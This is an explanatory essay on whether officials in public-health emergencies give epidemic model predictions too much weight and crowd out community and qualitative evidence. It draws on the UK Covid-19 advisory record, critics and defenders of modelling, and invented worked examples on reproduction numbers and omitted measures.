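# Overreliance on model predictions in public-health emergencies, and the loss of community and qualitative evidence

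## What model predictions and community intelligence tell officials in an emergency

Epidemic models are mathematical descriptions of how an infection spreads through a population. Modellers use what they know about the pathogen, the course of the illness and the contacts between people to calculate how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths may follow. Governments use the results to plan hospital beds, decide when to impose or lift restrictions, and allocate staff or vaccine. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) reports that modelling informed Britain's control of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in the 1990s, foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 and pandemic influenza in 2009.

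Officials also receive community-based intelligence, which is information from the people an epidemic affects and from those who live or work among them, such as alerts, complaints, rumours and reports of deaths. Qualitative evidence is recorded in words rather than counts and comes from interviews, observation, group discussions or professional judgement. The two overlap a good deal. Critics of emergency decision-making argue that officials give model predictions too much weight and that knowledge from communities loses influence as a result.

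### Forecasts, projections and risk scores

"Model prediction" is an umbrella term, and it covers outputs that officials should read in quite different ways.

A forecast states what its makers expect to happen, with a probability or range. Epidemic forecasts work only over short periods, and Medley (2022) explains why in *A consensus of evidence*. Most of the people who will fall ill in the next week or two are already infected, so forecasters don't need to assume anything about future transmission. Beyond one or two generations of infection, the numbers depend on how people will behave, which nobody can forecast accurately. Medley co-chaired SPI-M-O, the committee of epidemic modellers that reported to SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies.

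A projection states what would happen if certain assumptions held. From September 2020, SPI-M-O projected the current rate of transmission forward for three to six weeks, assuming that neither policy nor behaviour would change. That autumn, its projections showed that daily hospital admissions in England could match or exceed those of the spring. Longer projections, which modellers usually call scenarios, vary assumptions such as how well a vaccine works or when a government lifts restrictions. *Chapter 5* (2023), the modelling chapter of an official British report for future chief medical and scientific advisers, says that people often mistake scenarios for predictions. Forecasts and projections are easy to confuse because both appear on a slide as a line on a graph.

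An AI risk score is a probability or grade that software assigns to a place or person based on patterns in past data. *Use Case 2*, a guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), describes one example, AIME, which combines doctors' reports of dengue cases with data on terrain, roofing types and thunderstorms to predict where the next outbreaks will occur to within 400 metres. UNDP puts its accuracy at 81 percent, but the guide gives no false-alarm rate, and where outbreaks are rare, a system could reach 81 percent by never predicting one. Officials also can't determine from a high score alone what they should do about it. Unlike a transmission model, a risk score need not represent how an intervention would work, so modellers may not be able to use it to estimate what would happen if, for example, people halved their contacts.

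### The reproduction number and an invented outbreak

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people infected by one case. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1.

Suppose that in an invented outbreak each case infects 1.8 others, that isolation prevents 80 percent of an isolated patient's transmission, and that there are 100 infected people at the start. If *s* is the share of patients who go into isolation, then

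R = 1.8 × (1 − 0.8 × *s*)

and each generation of cases is R times the size of the one before. After six generations the results look like this:

| Share of patients isolated | Reproduction number | Cases in the sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | about 3,401 |
| 20 percent | 1.51 | about 1,195 |
| 50 percent | 1.08 | about 159 |
| 70 percent | 0.79 | about 25 |

R falls to 1 when about 56 percent of patients go into isolation, a useful figure that hardly anyone would guess. People are bad at judging the effects of repeated multiplication intuitively, which is a good part of the reason to use models. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues give a real example from the debate about relaxing British restrictions over Christmas 2020. With R at 2 during the relaxation and 0.8 under lockdown, each day of relaxation would take five days of lockdown to undo.

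The share of patients isolated is an input to the model. If the modeller enters 70 percent, the projected epidemic dies away. Whether 70 percent of patients will go into isolation depends on whether families come forward, and that may depend on who will feed the children, whether relatives can visit the ward, or what people in the next village say happened to the last person who went. If officials plan on 70 percent and get 50, the outbreak grows when they expected it to shrink. The model can show how much the share matters, but somebody has to ask the community to learn what it is likely to be. The same is true of the projections for the 2026 Ebola epidemic in Congo.

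R has other limits even when the inputs are right. It is an average, so it can be 0.9 nationally but 1.5 in one town. According to *Chapter 5*, British estimates of R also reflected transmission two to three weeks earlier. And R doesn't measure how many people are ill. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues point out that estimates of 1.2 to 1.5 in August and September 2020 coincided with cases rising slowly from a low base, while estimates were lower in December, when hospital admissions were fast becoming unmanageable.

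### From a case report to a minister's briefing

The British coronavirus response left an unusually full record of how a prediction reaches a minister, and something drops out at every step.

When a patient tests positive, the report becomes one row in a line list, a spreadsheet with columns for details such as age, place and date. The list leaves out anything without a column, such as why the patient waited four days before seeking help, or who else in the house had a fever and refused a test. It also leaves out people who never reach a clinic or a tester. For *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (2025), Hadley, Rich and colleagues interviewed 27 modellers, advisers and officials from 13 countries and jurisdictions, and asked many of them to name their biggest mistake in the use of modelling. One answer was that surveillance was thinner in marginalised communities than elsewhere,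 which biased the data, and that indigenous communities had to use national models in place of local ones.

Next, someone has to turn the policy question into one that a model can address. In Britain the civil servants of the SPI-M-O secretariat did this with the committee's chairs. Some questions cannot be adapted this way. As Teerawattananon, KC and colleagues (2022) observe in *Recalibrating the notion of modelling for policymaking during pandemics*, disease models cannot explain why people refuse a vaccine; that takes surveys of the people concerned. The modellers then estimate quantities such as R and the severity of the disease from the line lists, and fill the gaps with assumptions. Officials supplied some of these assumptions, such as the speed of the vaccine rollout, and left others to the modellers' judgement. Behaviour is the hardest part to quantify. Teerawattananon and colleagues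 list conditions in poorer countries, such as daily wage work and several generations sharing a home, that can make distancing impossible, and warn that models adapted from rich countries may not adequately reflect local constraints. Infection models usually leave out the economic costs and social harms of a measure.

The results then went to the committee. For each question, SPI-M-O looked at two or more independent analyses. It combined estimates of R statistically, giving equal weight to at least three models and often more than ten. For scenarios, it compared the results and described in words what they had in common. Using several analyses guards against coding errors and one team's bias, but readers further up see less of the disagreement. Medley thinks the text of these consensus statements is more useful than the graphs, and says that civil servants largely wrote the statements for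 other civil servants. *Science and policy in extremis*, an analysis of Britain's early response, notes that the statements are public but the committee's minutes are not.

SAGE considered modelling alongside evidence from virology, clinical medicine, public health and the behavioural sciences. But a SAGE participant recalled, in a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), that the modellers on SPI-M-O had often settled the consensus before SAGE discussed it. The behavioural scientists had a separate subgroup, SPI-B. Medley told the inquiry that its links with the modellers were "non-existent initially", as quoted in the inquiry chair's report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). Modellers' assumptions about how people would behave could therefore reach SAGE without a behavioural scientist having looked at them. *Bespoke science* (2025), a critique of advisory committees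 in the pandemic, adds that SAGE had no socioeconomic experts and that SPI-B's task was to help people follow measures that medical experts had recommended. Hallett nevertheless concludes that SAGE worked well and gave high-quality advice under intense pressure, and both assessments can be right if SAGE did its job well but the job was too narrow.

The last step is the briefing. According to another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), SAGE's task was to distil the evidence for decision-makers, and scientific advice was only one part of what ministers had to weigh. Hadley and colleagues describe how the secretariat agreed slide headings with Cabinet Office officials, and how the standard became whether a policymaker who read only the headings would grasp the implications. This is sensible for busy readers, but a heading has little room for a range or a list of assumptions. The message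 may also pass through several more people before a minister hears it, which Hadley and colleagues call "re-translation". Medley describes constant temptation and pressure to show less uncertainty to make decisions easier, and one of the interviewees said their biggest mistake was letting policymakers claim more certainty than the models contained.

Other countries passed modelling results to officials in different ways. In South Korea, modelling teams worked separately and sent their reports straight to government, where an infectious disease specialist who was not a modeller interpreted them. In Canada, the Chief Public Health Officer interpreted the results. Some information is inevitably lost in any country, since no minister can read ten models, but the conditions attached to a number are lost more easily than the number itself.

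### What communities and practitioners know

Community health workers are usually residents with short training who visit households and report unusual illness or deaths, often by phone. Their alerts can arrive before any laboratory result and can include deaths that no clinic recorded. An alert cannot establish a cause, because three fevers in one compound may be Ebola or malaria. The number of alerts also depends on how many workers there are, how much they are paid and how far neighbours trust them, so it does not measure the size of an epidemic, and a lack of alerts from a village is especially hard to interpret.

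Feedback systems collect people's questions, complaints and rumours through hotlines, radio phone-ins or volunteers who take notes. They are good at catching problems with the response itself, such as an ambulance crew that frightens people or a quarantine without food. Even a false rumour is useful evidence, because it may explain why patients stay at home. Officials cannot use these systems to estimate what proportion of people share a concern, because callers select themselves, and people who have no phone or have reason to fear the authorities do not call.

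In ethnography, a researcher spends weeks or months among people, watching what they do and talking with them about it. The researcher may learn why families insist on washing their dead, or who could persuade them to stop. Ethnography can also reveal causes that no one thought to ask about in a questionnaire. But it covers few places, and its findings may not hold in the next district and depend heavily on the researcher's interpretation. In a fast epidemic, the findings may also come too late unless someone did the research beforehand.

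Local doctors and vets notice from experience when a case is unusual, and a vet may know that two farms a mile apart on the map share a track and a trailer. But each sees only a small part of an epidemic, so even those who judge local cases correctly may not know whether it is growing nationally. They also tend to remember the striking cases, and their patients' or clients' interests may influence their advice.

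This kind of knowledge can be combined with models. Teerawattananon and colleagues want the people who carry out policies, and the public, to take part in modelling, because they know the logistical obstacles and the local customs. AIME already uses doctors' notifications. In *Collective crisis intelligence for frontline humanitarian response*, Peach, Berditchevskaia and colleagues (2021) reviewed 28 projects that combine information from affected people with AI, mostly for natural disasters and conflicts, and found a peer-reviewed evaluation of only one. Citizens or local communities actively used only eight, and most of the projects collected data without asking anyone for it, for example from social media posts. Combining AI with information from affected people could plausibly help, but as of 2021 it had been tested very little. When software reduces four hundred complaints to a count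 by category, the reasons people gave may also be lost, as they are in a line list.

### Overreliance, automation bias and crowding out

Overreliance means giving a prediction more weight than its accuracy and scope justify. A good forecast of hospital admissions, for example, deserves a lot of weight in decisions about beds but very little in decisions about how to conduct funerals, which are outside its scope.

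Automation bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments, is the tendency of individuals to follow automated advice and discount information that contradicts it. Crowding out occurs when one kind of evidence loses influence because another takes up the available attention, time or authority. This can happen without any error of judgement. If projections fill thirty-five minutes of a forty-minute daily meeting, field reports get five, even if everyone in the room understands the model's limits.

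Whether a prediction came true does not show whether officials relied on it too heavily. A 90 percent forecast range will miss the outcome about one time in ten, and officials who allowed for that have done nothing wrong. Projections are even harder to judge, because officials act on them. If a projection of 1,195 cases leads a government to build isolation wards that families are willing to use, and 25 cases follow, the response prevented the projected outbreak. Medley makes the general point that a decision's quality does not depend on its outcome, since the best decision available at the time can turn out badly and one that ignored the evidence can turn out well.

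Officials can rely too heavily on a prediction that turns out to be accurate. Suppose the 25 cases arrive as projected, but officials had dismissed reports that families in one district were hiding their sick, and a local priest, acting for his own reasons, persuaded those families to stop. The officials still gave the projection more weight than they had grounds for. Officials may also treat a correct projection of cases as settling whether to close schools, though that decision also involves harms the model doesn't include. Detecting overreliance requires knowing what information officials had at the time, what they did with the information that pointed the other way, and whether it would have changed a reasonable person's mind. This calls for minutes, messages and testimony, because comparing the forecast with the eventual count doesn't show how officials reached their decision.

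### Where the two sides part

Critics say that relying on model predictions narrows the measures officials consider and leads them to neglect what communities, field workers and social researchers know. Defenders say models are the best tools available for thinking ahead in an epidemic, and that governments cause the damage by misusing them or acting on them too late.

The two views share more than their advocates tend to admit. Medley, a modeller, writes that data matter far more than models, and Teerawattananon and colleagues call models the best tool for projecting outcomes but warn in the same paper against adopting one blindly. The two sides disagree on four questions. The first is whether projections determined the option set, meaning the measures that decision-makers compared, or whether politics and practical limits had already done so. The second is whether communities knew something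 that the models missed, and knew it early enough to be of use. The third is whether people defer to predictions or ignore them about as often. The fourth is whether human oversight does anything to correct deference where it occurs. Human oversight here means the arrangements under which people can understand, question, override or stop an algorithmic system.

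## The case that models narrow the options officials consider

The critics' complaint that models narrow officials' options predates the coronavirus pandemic and began outside epidemic policy. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling, who had spent years studying science advice and taking part in it, objected to the custom of giving ministers a single "definitive" reading of the evidence. He used the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where someone can measure the probability of an outcome, and uncertainty, where nobody can. He argued that advisers are under pressure to treat every uncertainty as a risk, so ministers don't hear from experts who read the evidence differently.

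Stirling's best evidence comes from energy policy. He compared 63 studies of the cost of the damage that different energy technologies do to health and the environment. Many gave a tiny uncertainty range or none at all, yet the studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude, and their overlapping ranges could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study would not see that there was still a choice to make. Stirling wanted advisers to give what he called plural and conditional advice, meaning several reasonable interpretations, each with its assumptions. The Bank of England already did something similar by publishing the differing recommendations of its interest-rate committee members, along with their reasons.

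### How a measure drops out

No critic who made this case about disease control sets out the whole mechanism in one place, but their accounts fit together. It starts with parameters, the numbers a modeller must supply before a model can run. To compare two measures, the modeller needs a figure for how much each changes people's contacts or their chance of infecting others. Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, shows how much such figures can leave out. The Imperial College team's March 2020 projections assumed that closing schools would raise contacts in students' households by 50 percent and in the community by 25 percent. In practice, most schools stayed open for vulnerable children and the children of critical workers, and each school had to work out who qualified. Pawson concludes that a fixed number cannot represent a measure that people keep reinterpreting, resisting and growing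 tired of.

Modellers include a measure even when they have only a poor estimate of its effect. But if nobody has estimated the effect of a health office feeding the children of isolated patients, they leave that measure out, although nobody has decided against it.

Models also simplify the control measures they include. In *The social and political lives of zoonotic disease models*, Leach and Scoones (2013) examined two models of the Ebola epidemics in Congo in 1995 and Uganda in 2000. Both teams of modellers treated the control measures as the same in each country, and both concluded that speed was critical. But the response in Uganda had drawn on the Acholi people's own rules for epidemics, under which the patient stayed in a marked house and a survivor provided food and care. Leach and Scoones think this difference, as well as speed, may have affected the outcome. The models had no variable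 for it, so modellers could use them to recommend an earlier response but not a different kind of response.

Officials receive projected case numbers for the modelled measures and a paragraph of description for the others. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, warn that once attention centres on a number with a neat story attached, people can lose sight of other explanations and other options can lose support. (The critics are less independent of one another than they may appear. Stirling also signed this manifesto, and he had written a book with Leach and Scoones.) Rhodes and Lancaster (2020), in *Mathematical models as public troubles in COVID-19 infection control*, suggest that numbers appeal to people because a projection replaces an unknown future with one they can plan for, which gives them a sense of security. Experiments can test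 whether people actually give quantified information extra weight.

Model results also lose their caveats as they move up to decision-makers. Leach, MacGregor and colleagues (2021), in *Post-pandemic transformations*, write that politicians facing competing views and public pressure find a model's false certainties appealing, and that caveats are "easily pushed aside". Sometimes the policy a projection assumes is lost along with its uncertainty range. Rhodes and Lancaster found that commentators in March 2020 treated death projections for different policies as successive revisions of one estimate. Losing the policy assumption may do the most to narrow the options considered, because people can no longer see from the projection that there was a choice of policies.

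The make-up of committees reinforces the pattern. Pawson complains that modellers and epidemiologists, rather than specialists in evaluating social programmes, dominated the ranks of senior advisers, although Britain's first-wave response consisted entirely of social interventions. According to Leach and Scoones, an emergency favours scientists who can deliver a model quickly and whose conclusions are likely to stay close to existing policy. A committee of such scientists will be good at improving estimates, but it cannot enter a field worker's report that families are frightened of the ward into a model, even if the report is correct.

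A model also shapes the questions officials ask later. Stirling points out that "what is best?", "what is safest?" and "is this tolerable?" are different questions. Officials who have a transmission model will tend to ask how far a measure reduces R, and whether children are fed does not affect the answer. Nobody then collects data on feeding children, so models still have no parameter for it when the next epidemic comes. The University of Birmingham's *Crisis computing and the edge of uncertainty* applies this concern to AI. Software that sorts reports and sets alert thresholds helps define what counts as a crisis before officials decide anything, and its speed can make further discussion look like delay.

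### An invented example with eight measures

In this version of the invented outbreak, 20 percent of patients isolate, so R is 1.51 and the sixth generation has about 1,195 cases. The government can afford one more measure and has eight proposals. Earlier studies estimate how much three of them reduce transmission. The other five would work by getting more patients to isolate, but nobody has measured how many more. The table gives the true effect of each proposal, which officials cannot know for the last five.

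| Measure | In the model? | True effect | Cases in the sixth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close schools | Yes | Transmission falls 12 percent | about 555 |
| Restrict travel between districts | Yes | Transmission falls 8 percent | about 724 |
| Impose an evening curfew | Yes | Transmission falls 5 percent | about 878 |
| Feed and look after patients' children | No | 60 percent of patients isolate | about 67 |
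| Open small isolation centres in villages | No | 45 percent isolate | about 234 |
| Let relatives visit the wards | No | 40 percent isolate | about 336 |
| Have neighbours, not police, escort patients | No | 30 percent isolate | about 655 |
| Answer rumours in a radio phone-in | No | 25 percent isolate | about 892 |

The modellers report that closing schools is the best of the three measures they compared. Officials close the schools, and the sixth generation has 555 cases. Looking after patients' children, which the model did not include, would have brought R down to 0.94 and left 67 cases in that generation. The modelling contains no errors, and officials have read the results correctly. The phone-in, which the modellers also left out, does worse than anything in the model, so a measure is not good just because it was omitted.

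### Why more precision does not reveal the mistake

Suppose the early estimates are rough. The range for school closure runs from 400 to 750 cases and the range for travel restrictions from 550 to 900, and officials choose travel restrictions. Compared with the best of the eight measures, they end up with 657 extra cases:

724 − 67 = (724 − 555) + (555 − 67) = 169 + 488

Choosing the wrong measure among the three accounts for 169 of the loss, and leaving out the best measure accounts for 488. With better data, the ranges shrink until school closure is clearly ahead, and the 169 disappears. The 488 remains, because data on schools, travel and curfews contain no information about who will look after a patient's children. Officials become justifiably more confident about the three measures, and may see less reason to look for others. *Making pandemics big* (Rhodes and Lancaster, 2022) describes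 a fixation in policy with how precise projections are and whether they come true. In this example, precise and accurate projections would leave three-quarters of the loss in place.

The usual check on a model is a sensitivity analysis, in which modellers vary the inputs to see how much the results change. Saltelli and colleagues want modellers to vary everything uncertain at once, which often reveals far more uncertainty than the modellers first claimed. When three of them did this for forecasts of irrigated land, the estimates varied more than fivefold. Leach and Scoones object that rerunning a model cannot correct a mistake in how modellers framed the problem. Both points apply here. Wider ranges would have made officials less sure about closing schools, but would not have added childcare to the options they considered. Modellers could add all eight measures to the model, but Saltelli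 and colleagues warn that uncertainty builds up with each new parameter, possibly until the predictions are useless.

Officials would not need a full estimate to find the missing measure. Looking after children beats school closure if it raises the share of patients isolating above about 33 percent, where R falls to 1.33, the same as with school closure. Officials need to know whether the share would be nearer 25 percent or 50, and they could plausibly learn this from a few days of interviews with families who have refused isolation. The interviews might instead show that only 22 percent of patients would isolate, in which case the sixth generation would have about 1,065 cases, more than under any of the modelled measures.

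### What a faster plan can lose

In *Why AI must include community voices*, which is about emergency management in the United States, Clark-Ginsberg and Jensen raise a different objection. They argue that planning builds relationships and gets people to act, and this would matter even if the data were complete. They also say that tools built on existing datasets will miss what people know but nobody has recorded, which is the parameter problem again.

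Suppose software could draft in an afternoon the same plan for looking after patients' children that three weeks of village meetings would produce. Through the meetings, the health office would also learn who can cook for forty people, a village head would make a promise in front of his neighbours, and families would learn whom to call. The software would provide only the document. If patients isolate only when they trust the people making the offer, the plan might reach 60 percent of them with the meetings and 35 percent without, resulting in 67 cases rather than about 474.

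Meetings take time, and cases in this outbreak more than double in three weeks if a generation of infection lasts about ten days. The argument is therefore strongest for planning done before an epidemic starts. Clark-Ginsberg and Jensen don't compare emergencies with and without joint planning. They don't want emergency managers to avoid AI, and they describe a community group recovering from the 2025 Los Angeles fires that uses it to search thousands of survivors' messages for unanswered questions and unmet needs. Software used this way could add to the options officials consider.

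### Bird flu, the critics' most detailed case

In September 2005, two teams published simulations of how H5N1 bird flu might spread among people in Thailand. Both concluded that mass use of antiviral drugs, with quarantine and other measures, could contain an outbreak at its source. One team estimated that this would take two to three million courses of the drugs, and the other 100,000 to one million. Leach and Scoones say these models drove the international response, and they sharply criticise the inputs to the more influential one. It used French data for the time between infections, data from Sheffield in 1957 for infection rates by age, and a study of infection on an aeroplane for the incubation period. Its simulated epidemic also started in a thinly populated rural area, whereas a later statistical study found that outbreaks in poultry were most likely in crowded lowlands where ducks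 fed in harvested rice fields.

Researchers who had studied markets and farms firsthand had relevant findings too, but policymakers could easily dismiss them as anecdote. Leach and colleagues add that vets objected to the mass killing of backyard chickens, which they thought would ruin livelihoods and do little to stop the virus. Doctors who had treated patients questioned assumptions about transmission. In the end, the virus had only limited spread between people. About 350 people died of it worldwide, and over a billion chickens were destroyed.

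This is good evidence that officials overlooked useful knowledge, but weaker evidence that the models were the reason. The World Health Organization already had a stockpile of 120,000 antiviral courses, so officials were considering drugs before either simulation appeared. An editorial in *Nature* had demanded action four months earlier, and Leach and Scoones themselves describe a policy world "desperate for 'evidence'" by the time the models arrived. The two critical accounts also attribute different policies to the same two models, mass drug treatment in the 2013 article and mass slaughter of poultry in the 2021 one. Simulations of drugs and quarantine for people have little bearing on whether to slaughter poultry. The rice-and-duck study, also a model, influenced Thailand's efforts to restructure duck farming, which the 2005 simulations did not cover.

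### Other ways to lose an option

Officials can consider measures that a model leaves out. Ministers adopted protective equipment, surface cleaning and a scheme to preserve jobs, although none of these was among the interventions in the Imperial College model that Pawson criticises. All three appear in his own list of British coronavirus measures. Considering more options can also mean considering bad ones. Pawson suggested in November 2020 that it might be time to stop trying to suppress the virus and learn to live with it, about two months before coronavirus admissions to British hospitals peaked.

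Short deadlines narrow choices even without a model, since a minister with one afternoon will not compare eight measures properly. Political and bureaucratic preference can do the same. Stirling mapped how leading advisers on genetically modified crops ranked the policy options under different assumptions. Civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use", but when he finally presented them to the minister, Mo Mowlam, she welcomed them. The people around her had been keeping the alternatives from her. Stirling also says that committees working with qualitative evidence face the same pressure to agree, so replacing the modellers with anthropologists wouldn't by itself keep the options open.

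Politics may also influence which model is used. The standard package of Ebola controls was in place by the 1990s, years before the two models that Leach and Scoones discuss. The modellers used data from responses that had already applied those controls, so it is unsurprising that their results supported them. Saltelli and colleagues likewise complain that political rivals use models to support agendas they already hold.

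Models can also widen a discussion. Rhodes and Lancaster point to a flood-risk project in which scientists set aside their usual methods and rebuilt their models in discussion with members of the public. Even the simple formula in the invented outbreak could do this. Closing schools, restricting travel and imposing a curfew together would leave R at 1.16, whereas getting 56 percent of patients to isolate would bring it to 1 without any of those measures. An official who saw both results would have good reason to ask families what keeps them from coming forward.

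To tell these explanations apart, a historian would need dated lists of the options officials were considering. If childcare disappeared from the list after the modellers said they had no figure for it, the model probably narrowed the choice, unless a minister had already ruled childcare out. The requests sent to the modellers matter just as much, because if ministers chose which three measures to model, they had narrowed the options before any model was run. The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate, but if it explains the narrowing, rushed decisions made without a model should have equally short lists.

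Interviews can fill gaps in the record, though people tend to give neater reasons afterwards than they had at the time. For *Making pandemics big*, Rhodes and Lancaster interviewed modellers and other scientists about the two weeks before Britain's first lockdown, and they point to many influences besides the models on how evidence was used. A measure whose effect was first estimated partway through an epidemic would provide stronger evidence. If officials had ignored ward visits for two months and began considering them in the week a team estimated their effect, with the same ministers and the same deadlines, neither politics nor lack of time would easily explain the change.

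## The case that the fault lies in how governments use models

Defenders of modelling ask what officials would use instead. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic will unfold is running a model. An official who says that closing the schools should be enough is assuming something about how often children infect one another and where they will go instead. Epstein, who builds computer simulations of societies, calls this an implicit model, whose assumptions nobody has written down, checked for consistency or compared with data. When people ask whether he can validate his model, he likes to ask the same about their implicit one.

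Other people can test a written model. In the invented outbreak, isolation prevents 80 percent of a patient's transmission, and R falls to 0.79 if 70 percent of patients isolate. A nurse who has seen how crowded the wards are may think isolation prevents only half. She can replace 0.8 with 0.5 in the formula and find that R would be 1.17, so the outbreak would keep growing. She couldn't do this with a minister's hunch. Epstein thinks this habit of open doubt lets "the lowliest peasant" challenge "the most exalted ruler". But few nurses could rerun a full epidemic model, even if they could get hold of it. Readers also see only the assumptions the modelers included, so they may not notice that childcare is missing.

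Epstein lists sixteen reasons to build a model other than prediction, among them finding new questions, deciding what data to collect and revealing trade-offs. He points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes, though nobody can use it to predict when the next one will happen. An epidemic model that forecasts badly may still help explain an outbreak. He also says that modellers can incorporate ethnographic expertise and that models do not remove the need for judgement, which most critics would accept.

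### Measures without a track record

Officials facing a new virus have to compare measures that nobody has tried against it. The Imperial College team argue in *Policy impact of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team* (2024) that models are particularly important at this point, because so much is uncertain and modellers can explore what an intervention might do. They are defending their own work, but other kinds of evidence were scarce. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review with a search date of January 2024, found 97 studies of how well Britain's coronavirus measures worked. Of these, 85 were modelling studies, nine were observational and only three tested an intervention directly.

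The review also poses a problem for defenders of the models. It found multiple quality problems in the modelling studies but rated six of the other twelve studies as high quality. The best evidence, rated only moderately certain, was for schemes that tested the contacts of cases and released them from quarantine. The evidence for school measures and for lockdown was of low certainty. Officials can use a projection to consider an untried measure, but someone still has to find out whether it works once it is in place.

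Comparing several models also reveals disagreements that a single expert would settle privately. Medley described SPI-M-O's process to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023*, 2023). Each Tuesday the modelling teams discussed their estimates of R. A team whose estimate was far from the rest had to explain it, and often the team had used different data or assumptions. The estimate stayed in and affected the published range unless the other teams found a reason to exclude it.

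Mark Woolhouse, another modeller who attended SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that minority views did not always reach officials and ministers. Medley replied that asking every academic for their own view would have produced twenty bullet points, and that the inquiry should ask the readers whether the consensus statements had worked for them. A range shows a minister that the modellers disagree but not why, which is what Stirling wanted advisers to explain. Models may also agree about closing schools only because they all leave out childcare.

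### What the modellers were not told

Medley's main complaint to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry was that SPI-M-O knew too little about government policy to help as much as it could have. Any projection of more than a week or two includes an assumption about what the government will do. "We cannot make a policy-neutral model," he said. If ministers don't say what they might do, or when or why, modellers have to guess.

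Modellers also need to know what ministers would count as success. According to Medley, SPI-M-O did not know until January 2021 what the government would have regarded as a "less worse" 2020. Saving the National Health Service (NHS) was too broad an aim to work with. He gave the example of one intervention that saves a thousand lives, all in one group, and another that saves five hundred across society. Choosing between them is a value judgement, which he thinks belongs to elected politicians. But if they never say that the distribution matters, modellers may count only the total, and the first intervention will look twice as good. Another SPI-M-O participant said in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody had clearly stated the group's aim. When the aim changed to saving the NHS in late 2020, this participant inferred the change from ministers' public messages.

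An unclear aim can narrow the options before anyone runs a model. SPI-M-O's members could raise gaps, and Medley says they did so forcefully, but government decided which questions to pursue. In February 2020 officials kept asking about schools, which frustrated members who thought care homes would be a bigger problem. The existing plan was to let the epidemic pass in a single wave, and Medley said, "We were not being asked about alternatives to the strategy." The inquiry's findings, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), partly support him. The inquiry found that the lack of clear objectives made SAGE's early advice more conservative. SAGE's participants did not believe lockdown would be politically acceptable, so at first they did not model it.

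Officials can also narrow a discussion while trying to keep it relevant. Angela McLean, the government scientist who co-chaired SPI-M-O, recalls in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *23 November 2023* (2023) telling academics that a detail they found interesting did not matter for the policy question. This is sensible when the deadline is the next day, but if the question is too narrow, the dismissed detail may be the one that would have led officials to broaden it.

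Medley was defending the work of a committee he chaired, but some of his evidence supports the critics. He said school closure was the only such measure for which modellers had prior information. Officials may therefore have asked about schools partly because modellers could answer. He described the same circularity in work on inequality. Nobody had ever asked modellers to compare outcomes for different social groups, so they had not developed the models, and officials could reply that they didn't ask because the models did not exist. The lack of modelling on long Covid is harder to blame on the government's questions. SPI-M-O discussed the condition in February 2021, but Medley knew of no modelling of it by the committee. There was no formal case definition and no good data to base a model on, so a request from a minister at the time would not have produced a useful projection.

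David Halpern, a behavioural expert at Number 10, thought the modellers themselves had closed off the option of holding the virus down for a long period. In a September 2020 paper that counsel read to the inquiry, he blamed their "unshakeable conviction" that this was not viable. He recalled Medley telling SAGE in March that he was 100 percent certain of major second waves in Asia. Medley answered that the virus had indeed come back in every country, and that he remembered the discussion as being about whether a lockdown would solve the problem. The two accounts are compatible, because Medley could have been right that infections would return and still have made a delay of several months sound less useful than it was. According to the BBC, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, admitted that scientists had been wrong to think they could apply measures precisely enough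 to produce a manageable wave. Better instructions from ministers would not have corrected that belief.

The best evidence for Medley's explanation is the change in 2021. Cabinet Office staff began attending SPI-M-O's meetings, and McLean says in her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she arranged for two modellers to work part-time in the government's Covid-19 Taskforce. The modellers gathered that ministers would regard six months without a major surge as a success. They advised the government to lift restrictions in widely spaced steps and to give modellers the dates beforehand, because each step's effect takes several weeks to appear in the data. openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’* reports that Matt Keeling, another modeller, told the inquiry there had been no good dialogue with policymakers until then. Medley thinks the results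 became much more useful, even though many of the same people were doing similar modelling. But by then there were vaccines and everyone had a year's practice, so better communication can't fully explain the improvement.

### Interviews in thirteen countries and jurisdictions

Britain is only one case. Hadley and colleagues wanted to know whether people who had worked under other arrangements had run into the same problems. Of their 27 interviewees, 15 were modellers and 12 were scientific advisers or policymakers. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers found four ways of organising modelling:

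| How modellers worked | Where | Could they check one another's results? |
|---|---|---|
| One team | Hong Kong, Japan, Peru | No second team |
| Small teams sharing out the questions | South Africa | Too few people to repeat the work |
| Several teams and models under a committee | Britain, Canada, Colombia, Kenya, New Zealand | Yes |
| Separate teams reporting to non-modellers | South Korea, Uganda | The teams did not confer |

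France moved from one modelling team to several during the pandemic, and Australia used one team for scenarios and several for forecasts. Hadley and colleagues found that interviewees' experiences depended more on how modelling teams were organised, and how closely modellers worked with government, than on a country's region or income. They found no single best system, but thought isolated teams might be ineffective.

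Interviewees named some mistakes that defenders would expect. Governments had used worst-case scenarios to justify their actions, and an interviewee saw a risk in making models the primary reason for a lockdown. Another regretted relying on a single model. One answer was that models' predictions had been played down, which is the opposite of overreliance. Other answers are closer to the critics' view. Interviewees regretted working only with the health ministry, measuring too narrow a set of outcomes and leaving behavioural and economic scientists out of the modelling, which one of them thought had contributed to vaccine hesitancy. The use of national models for indigenous communities also fits the critics' view. Using several models would be a good remedy for relying on one, but it would not help those communities if all the models used the same thin data.

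Closer work with other disciplines was possible. Modellers in New Zealand analysed the trade-offs of isolation policies and linked some of their work to the Treasury's economic models. Interviewees also reported some analysis of trade-offs in Australia, Canada and Peru, but said there was none in Britain, Colombia or France. After the pandemic, Kenyan modellers began working with behavioural scientists from a school of anthropology on an outbreak of Rift Valley fever. Hadley and colleagues recorded whether such collaborations existed but did not assess their quality.

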